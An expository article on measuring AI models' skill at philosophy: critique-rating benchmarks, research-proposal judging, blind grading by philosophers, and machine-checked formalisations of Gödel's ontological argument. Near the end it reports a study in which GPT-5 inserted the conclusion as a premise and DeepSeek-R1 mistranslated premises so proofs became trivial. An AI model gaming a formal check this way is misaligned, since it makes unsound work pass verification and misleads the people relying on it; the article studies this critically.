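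Average losses are hard to interpret, because a model that understands nothing can still do fairly well by guessing the typical score. When Cooper and colleagues measured squared error, only a few leading models did better than a judge who gives every critique the average overall rating, which is a bit over 0.3. This doesn't necessarily mean the other models can't tell good critiques from bad, because squared error also penalizes extreme ratings. If every human rating were 0 or 1, a judge who was right 80% of the time would do better by answering 0.17 and 0.83 than by answering 0 and 1.

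They therefore also check whether a model ranks critiques of the same position in the right order. If it reverses two critiques, the penalty is the difference between their human scores, so reversing a 0.9 and a 0.1 adds 0.8, while reversing a 0.45 and a 0.43 adds only 0.02. If the model ties them, the penalty is half as large. Random guessing scored 0.173 on this measure and GPT-5 scored 0.080. Since guessing should get half of the comparisons wrong, GPT-5 got a little under a quarter wrong, with each comparison weighted by the difference in human scores.

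Newer and larger models generally did better than older and smaller ones from the same company. Cooper and colleagues had not assumed they would, because training a model to please users could make it a worse judge, and safety training could make it reluctant to question widely accepted ideas.

Extra "thinking", in which a model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, barely helped here, though it had brought rapid progress in maths and programming. Cooper and colleagues compared ten pairs of 2025 models with and without it. Claude Opus 4.1 improved slightly, from 0.090 to 0.086, but Claude Sonnet 4 got worse, from 0.098 to 0.112. Most differences were small compared with the margins of error. The researchers' best guess is that companies train this kind of thinking mainly on problems with checkable answers, and that it doesn't carry over to philosophy.

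### How closely the raters agree

A loss of 0.211 would be excellent if experts differed from each other by 0.3, but poor if they differed by 0.05. To measure how much experts differ, four raters scored the same 52 critiques, and two more scored some of them. They then discussed and revised their scores in two meetings totalling seven to eight hours, and also in writing. They were told to change a score only for reasons to do with the argument, not simply because others disagreed.

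The raters' average losses against the group's final average ranged from 0.081 to 0.127 before the discussion and from 0.058 to 0.069 after it. GPT-5's loss was 0.169. This comparison slightly favors the humans, because the average includes each rater's own final scores but not GPT-5's.

Comparing one person with another avoids that problem. On the 209 critiques that Oesterheld and Cooper had both rated, Oesterheld's loss against Cooper's first ratings was 0.139, while GPT-5's was 0.208. Two other raters had losses of 0.151 and 0.159 on smaller sets, and GPT-5's was again above 0.2. People's ratings were clearly closer to each other than to those of the best model of 2025, but even the experts' ratings differed somewhat.

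Most of the large initial disagreements were about what a text meant or how much detail a refutation needs. Discussion reduced the vast majority to 0.3 or less, but three remained large.

- In one case, the raters simply continued to find each other's interpretations implausible.
- Another concerned a claim that poverty doesn't make people less free, because only interference by others can do that. The critique compares somebody born without legs to somebody whose government removes their legs at birth, and finds it odd to call only the first of them free to walk. Raters disagreed about how compelling this was, and their overall scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.78.
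- The last concerned a proposal to make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, by relocating households if necessary. The critique says that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live. Scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.70, because the raters disagreed about whether the proposal had already taken this obvious point into account.

The disagreement about the legs example looks a lot like a disagreement about the conclusion. The example will seem convincing if you think freedom is about what you can do, but it may not if you think freedom is about what others do to you. Cooper and colleagues accept that raters' intuitions affected how they scored such arguments, and that these intuitions are often linked to the conclusions people already hold. They found that this caused much less disagreement than differences in interpretation did, but add that other raters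 might have produced different results.

Background knowledge also makes critiques hard to score. One position text argues that using IVF to select a deaf child is morally similar to deafening a newborn. The critique responds that the selected child would otherwise not have existed. It relies on person-affecting views, which hold, roughly, that an act is bad only if it is bad for somebody in particular. Many people find such views intuitive, but there are well-known arguments against them. Raters could score the critique at face value or take those arguments into account. They tried to strike a balance, but didn't always agree on where it lay.

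### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

In August 2026, Cooper and colleagues combined LMCA with two other tests to form the Conceptual Reasoning Index. LMCA makes up 60% of the score. ACCoRD, which tests whether a model's answers to related questions are consistent, makes up 20%. DTBench, a set of multiple-choice questions on decision theory, makes up the remaining 20%. A score of 0 corresponds to random guessing and 100 to the highest possible marks.

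The LMCA part of the index is now the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings, multiplied by 100, according to the research group Epoch AI. This replaces the weighted loss. Because human ratings are noisy, even a model with ideal judgement wouldn't reach 100. Cooper and colleagues put the realistic maximum at about 85, based on how well the raters agree. The maximum for the other two tests is close to 100, so the ceiling for the whole index is about 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91.

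On August 10, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the best score, 73.6, with a margin of error of 2.1. Scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely estimated that the best models would start to reach the LMCA ceiling in about a year. Consistency and decision theory make up 40% of the overall score, so it shouldn't be read as a grade for rating arguments alone. To reach 73.6, Opus 5 must have scored at least 56 on LMCA, even if it got full marks on the other two parts.

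Using a correlation solves the problem of models that guess the typical score, but it doesn't penalize a model that rates every critique 0.3 too high. Such a model would still be fine for ranking ten objections by quality, but less useful for judging whether a single objection is serious, because it would rate nearly all of them as serious.

The index also measures only how well models judge arguments, not how well they come up with them. Cooper and colleagues hope to test that too, by having one model write a new critique and another rate it after seeing how humans rated existing critiques of the same position. They say the second model's ratings are fairly accurate.

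Inventing good objections seems to be difficult. In *The Counterexample Game* (2026), Drucker and Mahowald had one copy of a language model look for counterexamples to a definition and another copy repair the definition, across 20 concepts and thousands of rounds. Experts judged many of the counterexamples invalid. A model that could reliably discard the invalid ones would be very helpful.

### Choosing between research proposals

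A second benchmark gave a much less encouraging result. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models, given two proposals for AI safety research, can pick the one that experienced researchers prefer. As in philosophy, there is no answer key, since nobody knows which project would turn out to be more valuable.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 prompts. One prompt, for instance, was about what research would help when a model passes its security tests but new attacks still succeed after its release. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them worked on each prompt, first alone and then in pairs, where they discussed their disagreements and revised their scores.

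Before discussion, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the other pair of researchers only 53% of the time, barely above chance. After discussion, the figure was 68% for preferences held with "strong" confidence, 42% for medium confidence and 46% for weak confidence. Baig and colleagues therefore kept only strong-confidence judgements in which the two scores differed by at least two points. They also limited how often a proposal could appear, because one proposal was in 40 of the 166 remaining pairs.

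This left 92 pairs, on which Baig and colleagues estimate human accuracy at 77%. For this estimate, they sampled a score for each proposal from the researchers who had not taken part in the original rater's discussion. The two scores could come from different people, one of whom might mark more strictly. On the 50 pairs where they could use someone who had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

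The best model, Claude Fable 5, got 60% right. The others scored as low as about 41%, and none of them was clearly better or worse than chance. Opus 5, which leads the Conceptual Reasoning Index, scored near chance.

The benchmark is also small. Its 92 pairs contain only 50 different proposals, and some proposals appear in up to ten pairs. A model's strong bias for or against a few of them could therefore noticeably raise or lower its score.

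Baig and colleagues found two faults in the models they tested. First, swapping the order of the proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. The trolley studies found order effects in philosophers too, but with a model it is easy to show both orders and average the results, as Baig and colleagues did. Second, the models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its prompt, despite instructions not to. On the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same prompt, hiding the prompt raised the models' accuracy by 17 points.

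One complaint about TASTE is that neither the researchers nor the models had enough time to form a considered opinion. The researchers had 90 minutes alone and 60 minutes in pairs for each batch of 15 proposals, or about ten minutes per proposal. Fable 5's score rose from 48% on its lowest effort setting to 60% on its highest, so it might have improved further with a larger budget. The other models tested did not improve as consistently.

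The comparison is also uneven, because the researchers discussed the proposals with a colleague and the models didn't. Before discussion, even the preferences researchers felt strongly confident about matched those of other researchers only 59% of the time. That is about the same as Fable 5's score, although the 59% includes close calls that the final benchmark leaves out. It would be more accurate to say that the models did worse than researchers who had discussed the proposals, rather than researchers in general.

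### Why the two results differ

GPT-5 ordered more than three quarters of LMCA's critiques correctly, again with bigger differences given more weight. Fable 5, a newer model, scored 60% on TASTE. Close calls can't explain the gap, because TASTE excludes them.

The main reason is probably that the two tests ask for different kinds of judgement. Almost everything needed to rate the Aunt Dahlia critique is on the page. To rate a research proposal, people have to predict whether a technique will work and decide which problems matter. Baig and colleagues analysed transcripts of the researchers' discussions and traced 23% of the disagreements to different expectations about techniques or future AI systems. Another 21% came from different ways of weighing importance, novelty and the chance of success. Asking how good a proposal is comes closer to asking for a verdict than to asking about one argument,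 so the contrast is roughly what Cooper and colleagues would predict.

A less favourable explanation is that LMCA contains more stylistic clues. Cooper and colleagues warn that critiques written by models are disproportionately weak, while the long ones written by the researchers themselves are almost always strong. A judge could therefore do quite well by recognising the style, without following the arguments. This wouldn't work on TASTE, because the same system wrote all of the proposals. Nobody has measured how much of the models' success on LMCA depends on style. Until someone does, the TASTE result is a reason to suspect that the LMCA scores overstate how well models judge arguments.

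The prompts also explain part of the gap. Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different prompts. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same runs, it was right on only about four of the other 18 pairs. Chance also matters, since each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points.

This suggests that someone working on Newcomb's problem would do better to ask a model whether a particular objection defeats a particular argument for taking one box than to ask which decision theory is more promising. The second question is more like choosing between research proposals, and there is much less evidence that models are good at that.

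### What agreement with experts is worth

Researchers have tried other standards for judging arguments. According to Cooper and colleagues, datasets from IBM's Project Debater, a project to build a debating machine, used crowd workers' ratings of arguments only one or two sentences long. DebateBench, a 2025 dataset, uses the scores judges gave speakers in competitive debates. But crowd workers are not experts, and a debating judge scores a whole speech, which may be good even if one of its arguments fails.

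TastyBench, described in *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste*, ranks 38 machine-learning papers by how quickly they gathered citations, rather than by human ratings. It then tests whether a model that sees only the core idea of each paper produces a similar ranking. Citations come from outside the test, but they also depend on fame and fashion. They would be an even worse guide in philosophy, where people often cite a paper because they think it is wrong.

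Expert ratings of single arguments are more relevant than any of these, but LMCA depends heavily on one expert, Cooper, who rated 946 of the original 951 critiques and all but 16 of the 1,461 in the larger version. A model is therefore penalized for not matching any slip or quirk in her ratings. On the 52 critiques that several people rated, GPT-5's loss was 0.206 against Cooper's first ratings but only 0.169 against the group's final average, so some of its apparent error was noise in her ratings. Cooper has since re-checked many of them.

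More raters from the same circle would reduce the noise, but not any bias they share. The six raters have similar interests, and several of them work together. Their agreement after eight hours of discussion may show that good reasons won, or that the group developed a common taste. TASTE suggests taking the second possibility seriously. Across all confidence levels, each pair's agreement with people outside the discussion was 53% before the discussion and 49% after it. LMCA has no such check. The better evidence for LMCA is that its raters, when they scored the critiques alone, were already closer to the group's final view than GPT-5 was.

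A stronger test would have philosophers from rival schools, such as convinced one-boxers and convinced two-boxers, rate the same critiques of both positions without discussing them. If their scores matched, it would be hard to explain the agreement by a shared outlook. If each side gave low scores to critiques of its own view, the ratings would just reflect which position the raters already held.

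The problem of style would be fairly easy to investigate. Someone could have one model rewrite every critique in the same style, check that the arguments were unchanged, and see whether the judges' scores fell. The test might also reveal a bias in the human raters. Cooper and colleagues hide the source of each critique, but say it is often obvious when a language model wrote it. A rater who expects "AI slop" may read such a critique less charitably.

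The hardest problem with scoring a model by its agreement with experts is that it loses marks when it correctly notices a flaw they all missed. This didn't matter much when models made mistakes like the one about Aunt Dahlia, where anyone can check the reasoning and see that the humans are right. It will matter more as scores approach the ceiling, because the model could have the better argument in a larger share of the remaining disagreements. A correlation doesn't distinguish those cases from ordinary mistakes, so someone has to read the model's reasons and judge whether they are sound.

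## Having philosophers grade the machine's work blind

A model that rates other people's objections well may still write poor philosophy, so someone has to read and grade its writing to find out. But readers who know that a machine wrote a text may dismiss it as slop, or be impressed that it makes sense at all. In blind grading, philosophers therefore grade a mixture of human and AI texts without knowing which are which.

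Another model could do the marking more cheaply, but it may be biased too. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts who compared literature reviews ranked the human ones first. An AI judge scored the reviews for overall usefulness on the Elo scale, which is used to rank chess players. It gave the human reviews 310 points and gave those by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 2,490 points. The AI judge seems to have rewarded the fluency typical of models.

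### Setting up the test

To test whether a model writes about Newcomb's problem as well as professional philosophers do, you would have both answer the same questions, with the same instructions and word limit. Otherwise, one side might score higher just because it got easier questions. You would also select answers the same way for both, since comparing the best of five human answers with the model's first attempt would favor the humans.

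Removing the author's name isn't enough to blind graders, because the style can show that an AI wrote the text. In *AI for Philosophy*, Strohmaier (2026) recalls reviewing a computer science paper that was clearly AI-written, whose sentences were "endless chains of semicolons and em-dashes". One remedy, as with LMCA's critiques, is to have a model rewrite every text in the same style.

The texts that represent human work must also be written without AI. Noichl (2026), in *Around 12% of philosophy published today might be AI-generated*, ran an AI detector on nearly 12,000 published philosophy papers, and about 12% of the text from 2026 scored above the threshold for AI-generated text. Older papers avoid this problem, but the model may have seen them in training, so commissioning new answers is safer.

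Graders also need a rubric, which is a list of criteria with a description of what earns each mark. If they settle on it before seeing any answers, they can't decide afterwards that what mattered was whatever their preferred side did well. But they also can't correct any mistakes they later find in it. For a benchmark called MoReBench, philosophers wrote detailed criteria for analysing moral dilemmas, and the best models scored only about 60–70%. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) attributes much of the shortfall to the criteria. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, Lazar says that some of the criteria were ambiguous and that the models' scores rose significantly once his team had tightened them. It therefore makes sense to try out a rubric on spare texts before settling on it.

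Like the raters of critiques, the graders should come from opposing schools of philosophy. If they all came from one school, a model could score well just by agreeing with them.

After scoring, the graders should guess whether a human or an AI wrote each text. If half the texts are human and the guesses are right about half the time, the blinding worked. If they are right much more often, prejudice for or against AI could be affecting the scores. A good test for this is to show the same text to some graders under a human's name and to others under a model's. This is better than comparing the scores of AI texts that graders recognised with the scores of those they took for human, because weak texts may be easier to recognise.

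### Recognising Daniel Dennett

Experts can be hard to blind, even when the model is weak by today's standards. In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser trained GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, on the writings of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett and the model the same ten questions and kept four of the model's answers to each, without picking the best. Readers then tried to find Dennett's answer among the five.

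Experts on Dennett's work were right 51% of the time, well above the 20% expected from guessing but much worse than the researchers had expected. *From Text to Discovery* (2026), a survey of how researchers use language models, cites such work as a sign that GPT-3 could write text comparable to a professional philosopher's. That goes too far, because the readers were trying to identify Dennett's answers, not judge which argument was best. A model can pick up a philosopher's favourite phrases and positions and still reason badly. The experiment is better evidence about blinding, because if experts could spot the real Dennett about half the time, graders in other experiments may often recognise authors too.

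### Standard stories and messier ones

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, had people grade the separate steps of moral reasoning. Six models from 2024 and early 2025 read short stories about moral problems. For each story, a model had to do five things:

- list the morally relevant features;
- give each feature a weight, with the weights adding up to 100;
- explain why each feature mattered;
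- reach an overall judgement;
- name any further information that would help.

Human writers did the same. Members of the public then compared the answers in pairs, choosing the better one for each step. The questions called every author, human or model, a "participant", but none asked the graders to guess which it was.

The first experiment used 12 stories from published research, answers by non-philosophers recruited online, and 590 graders. No model did significantly worse than the non-philosophers on any step, and four of the six did significantly better at identifying the relevant features.

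Published stories make the task easier because models may have seen them in training and their writers have usually cut irrelevant details. For the second experiment, Kilov and colleagues therefore took 12 stories from an unpublished collection that kept such details, and had GPT-4o remove morally loaded language. They also recruited 12 professional philosophers to write answers. This time, three models did significantly worse than non-philosophers at identifying the relevant features.

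The researchers estimated a number β for each model, with the non-philosophers' answers set at 0. The chance that a grader prefers the model's answer to a non-philosopher's is e^β / (1 + e^β). GPT-4o's β of 0.33 in the first experiment corresponds to a 58% chance. The table converts the significant results for identifying relevant features into these chances.

| Model | Published stories | New stories |
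|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No significant difference |
| o1 | 56% | No significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |

These differences are modest, and the graders often disagreed. In the second experiment, on average, 73% of a comparison's graders sided with the majority. If they had all chosen at random, about 64% would still have been in the majority, because there were only about nine graders per comparison.

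The human answers also had an advantage, because Kilov and colleagues picked the best of several human answers for each story but used each model's first answer. They did this in both experiments, so it doesn't explain why the models did worse in the second. Part of the reason could be that new non-philosophers wrote the human answers for the second experiment, and they may have been better at it.

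Newer results suggest that irrelevant details are no longer much of an obstacle for models. Lazar, who also worked on the original experiments, describes a follow-up in which models listed the morally relevant features of 1,000 stories, before and after researchers added distractions. The two lists largely matched, although a very small model did badly. Lazar concludes that this skill "basically seems solved" for written stories, but acknowledges that the test may be too easy. The test also measures consistency rather than correctness, since a model can pass by overlooking the same feature both times.

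### Lay graders and experts

The professional philosophers in the second experiment did not significantly outperform the non-philosophers on any step, although Kilov and colleagues had predicted that they would. Training in moral philosophy may not help much with everyday dilemmas, or the graders, who were members of the public, may have been unable to see what the training added. If the graders missed that, they would probably also miss shallow reasoning in a model's answer. Having philosophers grade the same pairs would help show which explanation is right.

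A well-known comparison of AI with an expert also used lay graders. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion and colleagues (2025) had Americans rate advice from GPT-4o and from The Ethicist, the *New York Times* advice column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. On average, participants rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

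This result is about perceived expertise, so it helps predict whose advice people will accept but is weak evidence about whose advice is better. People who need moral advice are often badly placed to notice what is missing from it. They may also rate advice highly because it agrees with what they already thought, or because it sounds balanced and kind. Lazar is sceptical of such ratings because length and style often sway them. Models can easily produce long, polished answers, while a columnist has limited space and must also entertain newspaper readers.

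A philosopher is more likely to notice that an essay on Newcomb's problem ignores the smoking lesion, or says causal decision theorists hold a view they reject. Philosophers may not be neutral, but they know the standard replies and are less likely to be impressed by an essay that doesn't address them.

### Three years of grading by philosophers

*Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?* (Meng, Ye and colleagues, 2025) came closer to the ideal by having people from philosophy do the grading. The researchers recruited 16 philosophy scholars and students in 2023 and repeated the experiment in 2024 and 2025, with a few dropouts. Each year, the participants proposed questions they thought would best separate human answers from AI ones. Eleven philosophy professors each answered one question from the list, and OpenAI's model answered all of them. The participants then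 graded the anonymous answers from 1 to 5 on six criteria, with a rubric they had designed together.

| Year | Model | Model's average | Professors' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 2.85 | 3.45 |
| 2024 | GPT-4 | 3.75 | 3.82 |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 4.35 | 3.91 |

In 2025 the model scored higher on every criterion. Its lead was largest for coherence (4.7 against 4.0) and smallest for originality (3.8 against 3.6). The result is more impressive because the graders picked questions they expected to expose a machine.

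But the professors' average covers at most eleven answers, while the model's covers the whole list, so the professors may have drawn harder questions. Participants received 40 yuan a year, or about $6, which gave the professors little reason to write their best. Nine of the 16 graders were students in 2023 and only four were professors, so many were grading work by their seniors. Meng and colleagues also report the averages without significance tests. The model's improvement from 2.85 to 4.35 is too large to dismiss easily, but its lead of 0.44 over the professors is much less secure.

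In yearly interviews, the same participants grew more convinced that AI can't really do philosophy. Many denied that it could be original, even though they had given it higher marks for originality than they gave the professors. In a later version of the paper, the researchers call this "a failure of expectation calibration", meaning that the participants didn't adjust their beliefs to fit their own blind scores. Weinberg (2026), in *A Failure of Expectation Calibration*, suggests that they may have been raising the standard that AI had to meet.

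Meng and colleagues suggest, more charitably, that the rubric left out things philosophers value, such as real perplexity and the courage to question basic assumptions. This is possible, but the participants wrote the rubric themselves, so they would have had to leave out what they cared about most.

Some of the conflict may also come from judging different things. One participant used a reductio ad absurdum, an argument that a view leads to an absurd result, against a model's case for free will. The model only repeated its original points or brought in an irrelevant theory. A model can write an answer that scores well and still fail to respond to an objection. Responses to objections matter more to someone who wants a critic to argue with, so a blind test should include them. For example, graders could read anonymous exchanges in which a philosopher presses the same objection on a model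 and on another philosopher.

### The AI Philosophy Competition

Zachary Goodsell and Elliott Thornley, philosophers at the National University of Singapore, have organised a competition for AI-written essays. Weinberg (2026) writes in *A Request from an AI* that the competition aims to find out how good AI is at philosophy, using a process that other philosophers can inspect. Entrants could submit up to three original essays on any philosophical topic by 31 October 2026. The essays had to be primarily AI-generated, with some human guidance allowed, and each needed a report explaining how the entrant produced it.

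The judges include David Chalmers, Hilary Greaves, John Hawthorne, Herman Cappelen and Branden Fitelson. The top three essays will win $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000, and another $5,000 is available for creative methods. The results are due at the end of January 2027.

Expert judges are a clear improvement on members of the public. But the judges know that every essay is mostly AI-generated, so the competition can't remove prejudice about AI. It also has no human essays for comparison, so winning doesn't show that an essay is better than what a good philosopher would write. The organisers could have tested this by mixing in unpublished human essays and having the judges score everything blind.

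Selection affects the result as well. Entrants could generate hundreds of essays and submit the best three. If the judges find even the winner weak, that will be strong evidence that current models, used in these ways, don't write good philosophy. A brilliant winner would show that they can, but not how often, or how much the person guiding the model contributed. The methodology reports should help with both questions if entrants describe their failed attempts and their own contributions honestly.

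Even an autonomous AI agent needed a human "custodian" to enter. An agent called Clips, which had generated an essay but had no custodian, emailed Weinberg to argue that under this rule the results could only show what an AI does "when a human vouches". The rule is practical, since someone has to handle the correspondence and the prize money, but it means that no essay reached the judges without a person's involvement.

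The choice of judges may matter too. Leiter Reports' *AI Philosophy Competition* (2026) calls the panel good but notes that it leans towards fairly technical areas, where language models might be expected to do better. Strohmaier also names decision theory and formal epistemology among the most promising areas for AI, because more of the work there can be verified. A strong essay on Newcomb's problem would therefore be weak evidence of how well models write on friendship or beauty. It also might not be a good guide for someone still deciding whether to take one box or two, because an essay can win by making an excellent case for one side.

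A new prize may come closer to a blind comparison. The Marc Sanders Foundation will offer two philosophy of mind prizes in 2027, one of which will permit AI assistance without requiring it. According to Weinberg (2026), in *Sanders Foundation Adds New Prize for 2027*, entrants for that prize must remove anything that might reveal whether a model helped them, or which one. Judges could therefore compare assisted and unassisted essays without knowing which essays had AI help. But entrants choose whether to use AI, so if the assisted essays did better, it might just be because better philosophers had chosen to use it.

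## Checking logic and consistency by computer

Style and prior opinions can sway graders even when they don't know who wrote a text. A computer can avoid this problem by testing whether a conclusion follows from its premises and whether someone's answers to related questions contradict each other. Neither test needs an answer key.

The first check requires someone to formalise the argument, which means extracting its premises, choosing a logic and encoding the argument in it. Programs then look for a proof or a counter-model, an imaginary situation where the premises are true and the conclusion is false. Finally, someone has to compare the encoding with the original wording.

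### Formalising Gödel's argument for God

In 1970 the logician Kurt Gödel showed his fellow logician Dana Scott a sketch of an argument for the existence of God. Scott changed it slightly and presented it in a seminar. *Notes on Gödel's and Scott's variants of the ontological argument* (Benzmüller and Scott, 2025) formalises both Scott's variant and a 1970 manuscript from Gödel's papers.

Gödel's only undefined term is "positive", which applies to properties. He assumes that:

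- for every property, either it or its negation is positive, but not both;
- any combination of positive properties is positive;
- positive properties are necessarily positive;
- whatever a positive property necessarily implies is also positive;
- necessary existence is positive.

A being is God-like if it has every positive property. An essence of a thing is a property that necessarily implies all of the thing's properties. A thing has necessary existence if, for each of its essences, there must be something with that essence.

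The argument first shows that a God-like being is possible. Being God-like combines all the positive properties, so it is positive too. If nothing could be God-like, then being God-like would imply every property, because statements like "everything God-like is green" would be trivially true. Since whatever a positive property implies is also positive, every property would then be positive, including the negations of positive ones, which Gödel's assumptions rule out.

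Now take a possible world that contains a God-like being. All its properties are positive, because if one were not, its negation would be positive and the being would have both. These properties are positive in every world, so anything God-like in any world has them. Being God-like is therefore an essence of this being. Necessary existence is also positive, so the being has it, and something God-like must exist in every possible world, including ours.

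The last step depends on the choice of logic. Arguments about what is possible or necessary need a modal logic, in which "necessarily A" is true at a world if A is true at every world that is possible from there. The basic logic, K, puts no conditions on which worlds are possible from which. KB adds symmetry, so if one world is possible from another, the second is also possible from the first. S4 instead requires that every world is possible from itself and that any world possible from a possible world is also possible. S5 has all three conditions.

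Without symmetry, our world might not be possible from the world that contains God, so something true in every world possible from there might be false in ours. Benzmüller and Scott's programs proved the conclusion of Scott's variant with symmetry as the only condition on which worlds are possible from which, and found counter-models in K and S4, which don't require symmetry. Somebody could therefore accept everything Gödel assumes about positive properties and still reject the conclusion by rejecting symmetry, although Benzmüller and Scott consider symmetry fairly uncontroversial. They also had to choose whether "everything" covers all possible things or only those that exist in a given world, but the main results were the same either way.

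For the encoding, they used Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks proofs in ordinary, non-modal logic. To express modal claims in it, they represented each claim by the set of worlds in which it is true. Gödel's definition of an essence becomes:

φ Ess x ≡ ∀ψ (ψx → □∀y (φy → ψy))

In words, φ is an essence of x if, for every property ψ that x has, necessarily everything with φ also has ψ.

### The contradiction in Gödel's premises

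The premises of Gödel's ontological argument contradict each other. Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo report in *The Inconsistency in Gödel's Ontological Argument* that nobody noticed the contradiction from the early 1970s until 2013, when an automated prover called Leo-II found it.

The problem is that Gödel's definition of essence doesn't require a thing to have its own essences. A property that nothing can have, such as being different from oneself, trivially implies every other property, so by this definition it is an essence of everything. For anything to have necessary existence, something would then have to be different from itself, so necessary existence is impossible. But Gödel assumes that necessary existence is positive, and his other premises imply that positive properties are possible.

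Contradictory premises imply everything, so Gödel's premises also prove that God does not exist. The philosopher Robert Adams had seen that an impossible property would count as an essence of everything and that unwelcome conclusions followed, but he didn't point out the contradiction. Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo needed a lot of time to understand and verify Leo-II's result.

Adding the clause "φx ∧" repairs the definition by requiring x to have the property φ. Scott had included it because it seemed natural. Gödel may have dropped it by accident, since his earlier notes contain it too. To check the repaired premises, Benzmüller and Scott used Nitpick, a program that searches for situations in which given statements are all true. It found one with a single world and a single, God-like being. This proves that the repaired premises are consistent, since contradictory premises can't all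 be true in any situation.

The repaired premises still imply that everything true is necessarily true, a surprising result that philosophers call modal collapse. Suppose it is raining in Paris. The God-like being then has the property of existing while it rains in Paris. Being God-like is its essence, so anything God-like in any possible world has this property. Since every possible world contains something God-like, it is raining in Paris in every possible world. Nitpick found a two-world counter-model to modal collapse in the logic without these premises, so the collapse comes from the premises about God.

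People who think it might not have rained have to reject one of the premises, but Benzmüller and Scott think Gödel probably welcomed the collapse. The computer can establish only that the premises imply it.

A program's failure to find either a proof or a counter-model is only weak evidence about whether an argument is valid. In *Gödel's and Scott's Variants of the Ontological Argument in Lean 4*, Benzmüller (2026) turned the steps of these arguments into 294 separate theorems and gave them to several automated provers. All 294 have proofs, but the provers together found only 232 of them within 60 seconds each.

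### What a valid proof leaves open

A valid proof doesn't show that its premises are true, and in this case the computer checks the reasoning without any information about what the premises mean. If you replace "positive" with "negative" throughout Gödel's proof, the same reasoning proves that an evil being necessarily exists. Formally, it is the same being under another name. Someone who finds Gödel's version more convincing must have reasons for thinking that goodness, unlike evil, behaves as the premises require. In *Symbolic AI and Gödel's Ontological Argument*, Benzmüller leaves the assessment of such results to theologians and philosophers.

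A proof can also be valid for an encoding that doesn't match the author's meaning. Gödel wrote that the combination of two positive properties is positive, and added in a footnote that this holds "for any number of summands". Read literally, the footnote includes combinations of one property or of none. Everything has the combination of no properties, because it sets no requirements. Benzmüller found that including these cases lets one prove that a God-like being is possible without assuming that whatever a positive property implies is positive. He suspects that the literal reading goes further than Gödel meant. Restricting the rule to combinations of at least one property blocks this proof.

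Formalisation is still useful to people who disagree about the premises, because it shows which premises are used to prove each conclusion. For example, Benzmüller's proof that there is at most one God-like being assumes only that, for every property, either it or its negation is positive, but not both, so doubts about necessary existence are no objection to that result. Another proof of the same conclusion might assume less, however.

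Readers of proofs in moral philosophy face similar choices. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved that every complete ranking of populations with different sizes and levels of happiness has at least one of six troubling implications, as *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) explains. One is the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any population of very happy people, some much larger population with lives barely worth living is better. Another is that a population can be better than one of the same size in which everyone is happier. Principles that rule out all six would put some populations in a circle, with each better than the next.

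A computer could check such a proof, but people would still have to decide which implication to accept, or whether some populations can't be compared. Language models might find new theorems of this kind with little human effort, since a computer can discard the invalid proofs. A philosopher would have to discard the valid but uninteresting ones, such as a proof whose definitions already contain the conclusion.

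### Using language models to formalise arguments

Language models have made some of this work easier. For his 2026 paper, Benzmüller used Claude to help move the Gödel and Scott formalisations from Isabelle/HOL to Lean. He didn't have to trust Claude, because the original files specified what each statement should be. A program compared 548 pairs of statements and found them identical, and Lean then checked every proof.

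This was a translation from one formal language into another, so a program could compare the two. There is no equivalent comparison when the original is in English. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) studied this problem using 303 short logic puzzles. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 had to translate English premises and a conclusion into Lean, then prove the conclusion or its negation if they could. Lean can check whether the proof is valid, but not whether the translation is faithful.

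When the models did the whole task in one go, 87–99% of their files compiled, and Kim and colleagues found no sign of systematic cheating. Models told to prove a particular answer usually reported failure if it didn't follow. The results were worse when the models had to settle on a translation first and then prove the conclusion from it. In 107 of 909 attempts, GPT-5 added a premise while writing the proof, and more than half of these additions were the conclusion itself.

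Comparing the two stages exposes added premises like these. DeepSeek-R1's mistakes were harder to catch because they were already in the translation. In one puzzle, a premise was about winning at a place and the conclusion was about winning at an event. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as if it were about the event, although its reasoning included a remark that this would make the proof trivial. In another, it translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores, and an AI judge checking the translations missed the error.

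The same thing could easily happen with the Aunt Dahlia argument. If a model translated "Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline" as "Bertie ought to marry Madeline", it could prove the conclusion in one line. Lean would accept the proof, but the argument would no longer be about deriving an "ought" from an "is".

One of Kim and colleagues' tests is useful for philosophy because it doesn't require knowing the answer. They asked models to prove the conclusion and, separately, to prove its negation. If a model proves both, either the premises contradict each other or at least one translation is wrong. On one of the two sets of puzzles, mistakes in the puzzles caused most of these cases. But a model that makes the same mistranslation both times will pass, so a person still has to read the formal premises.

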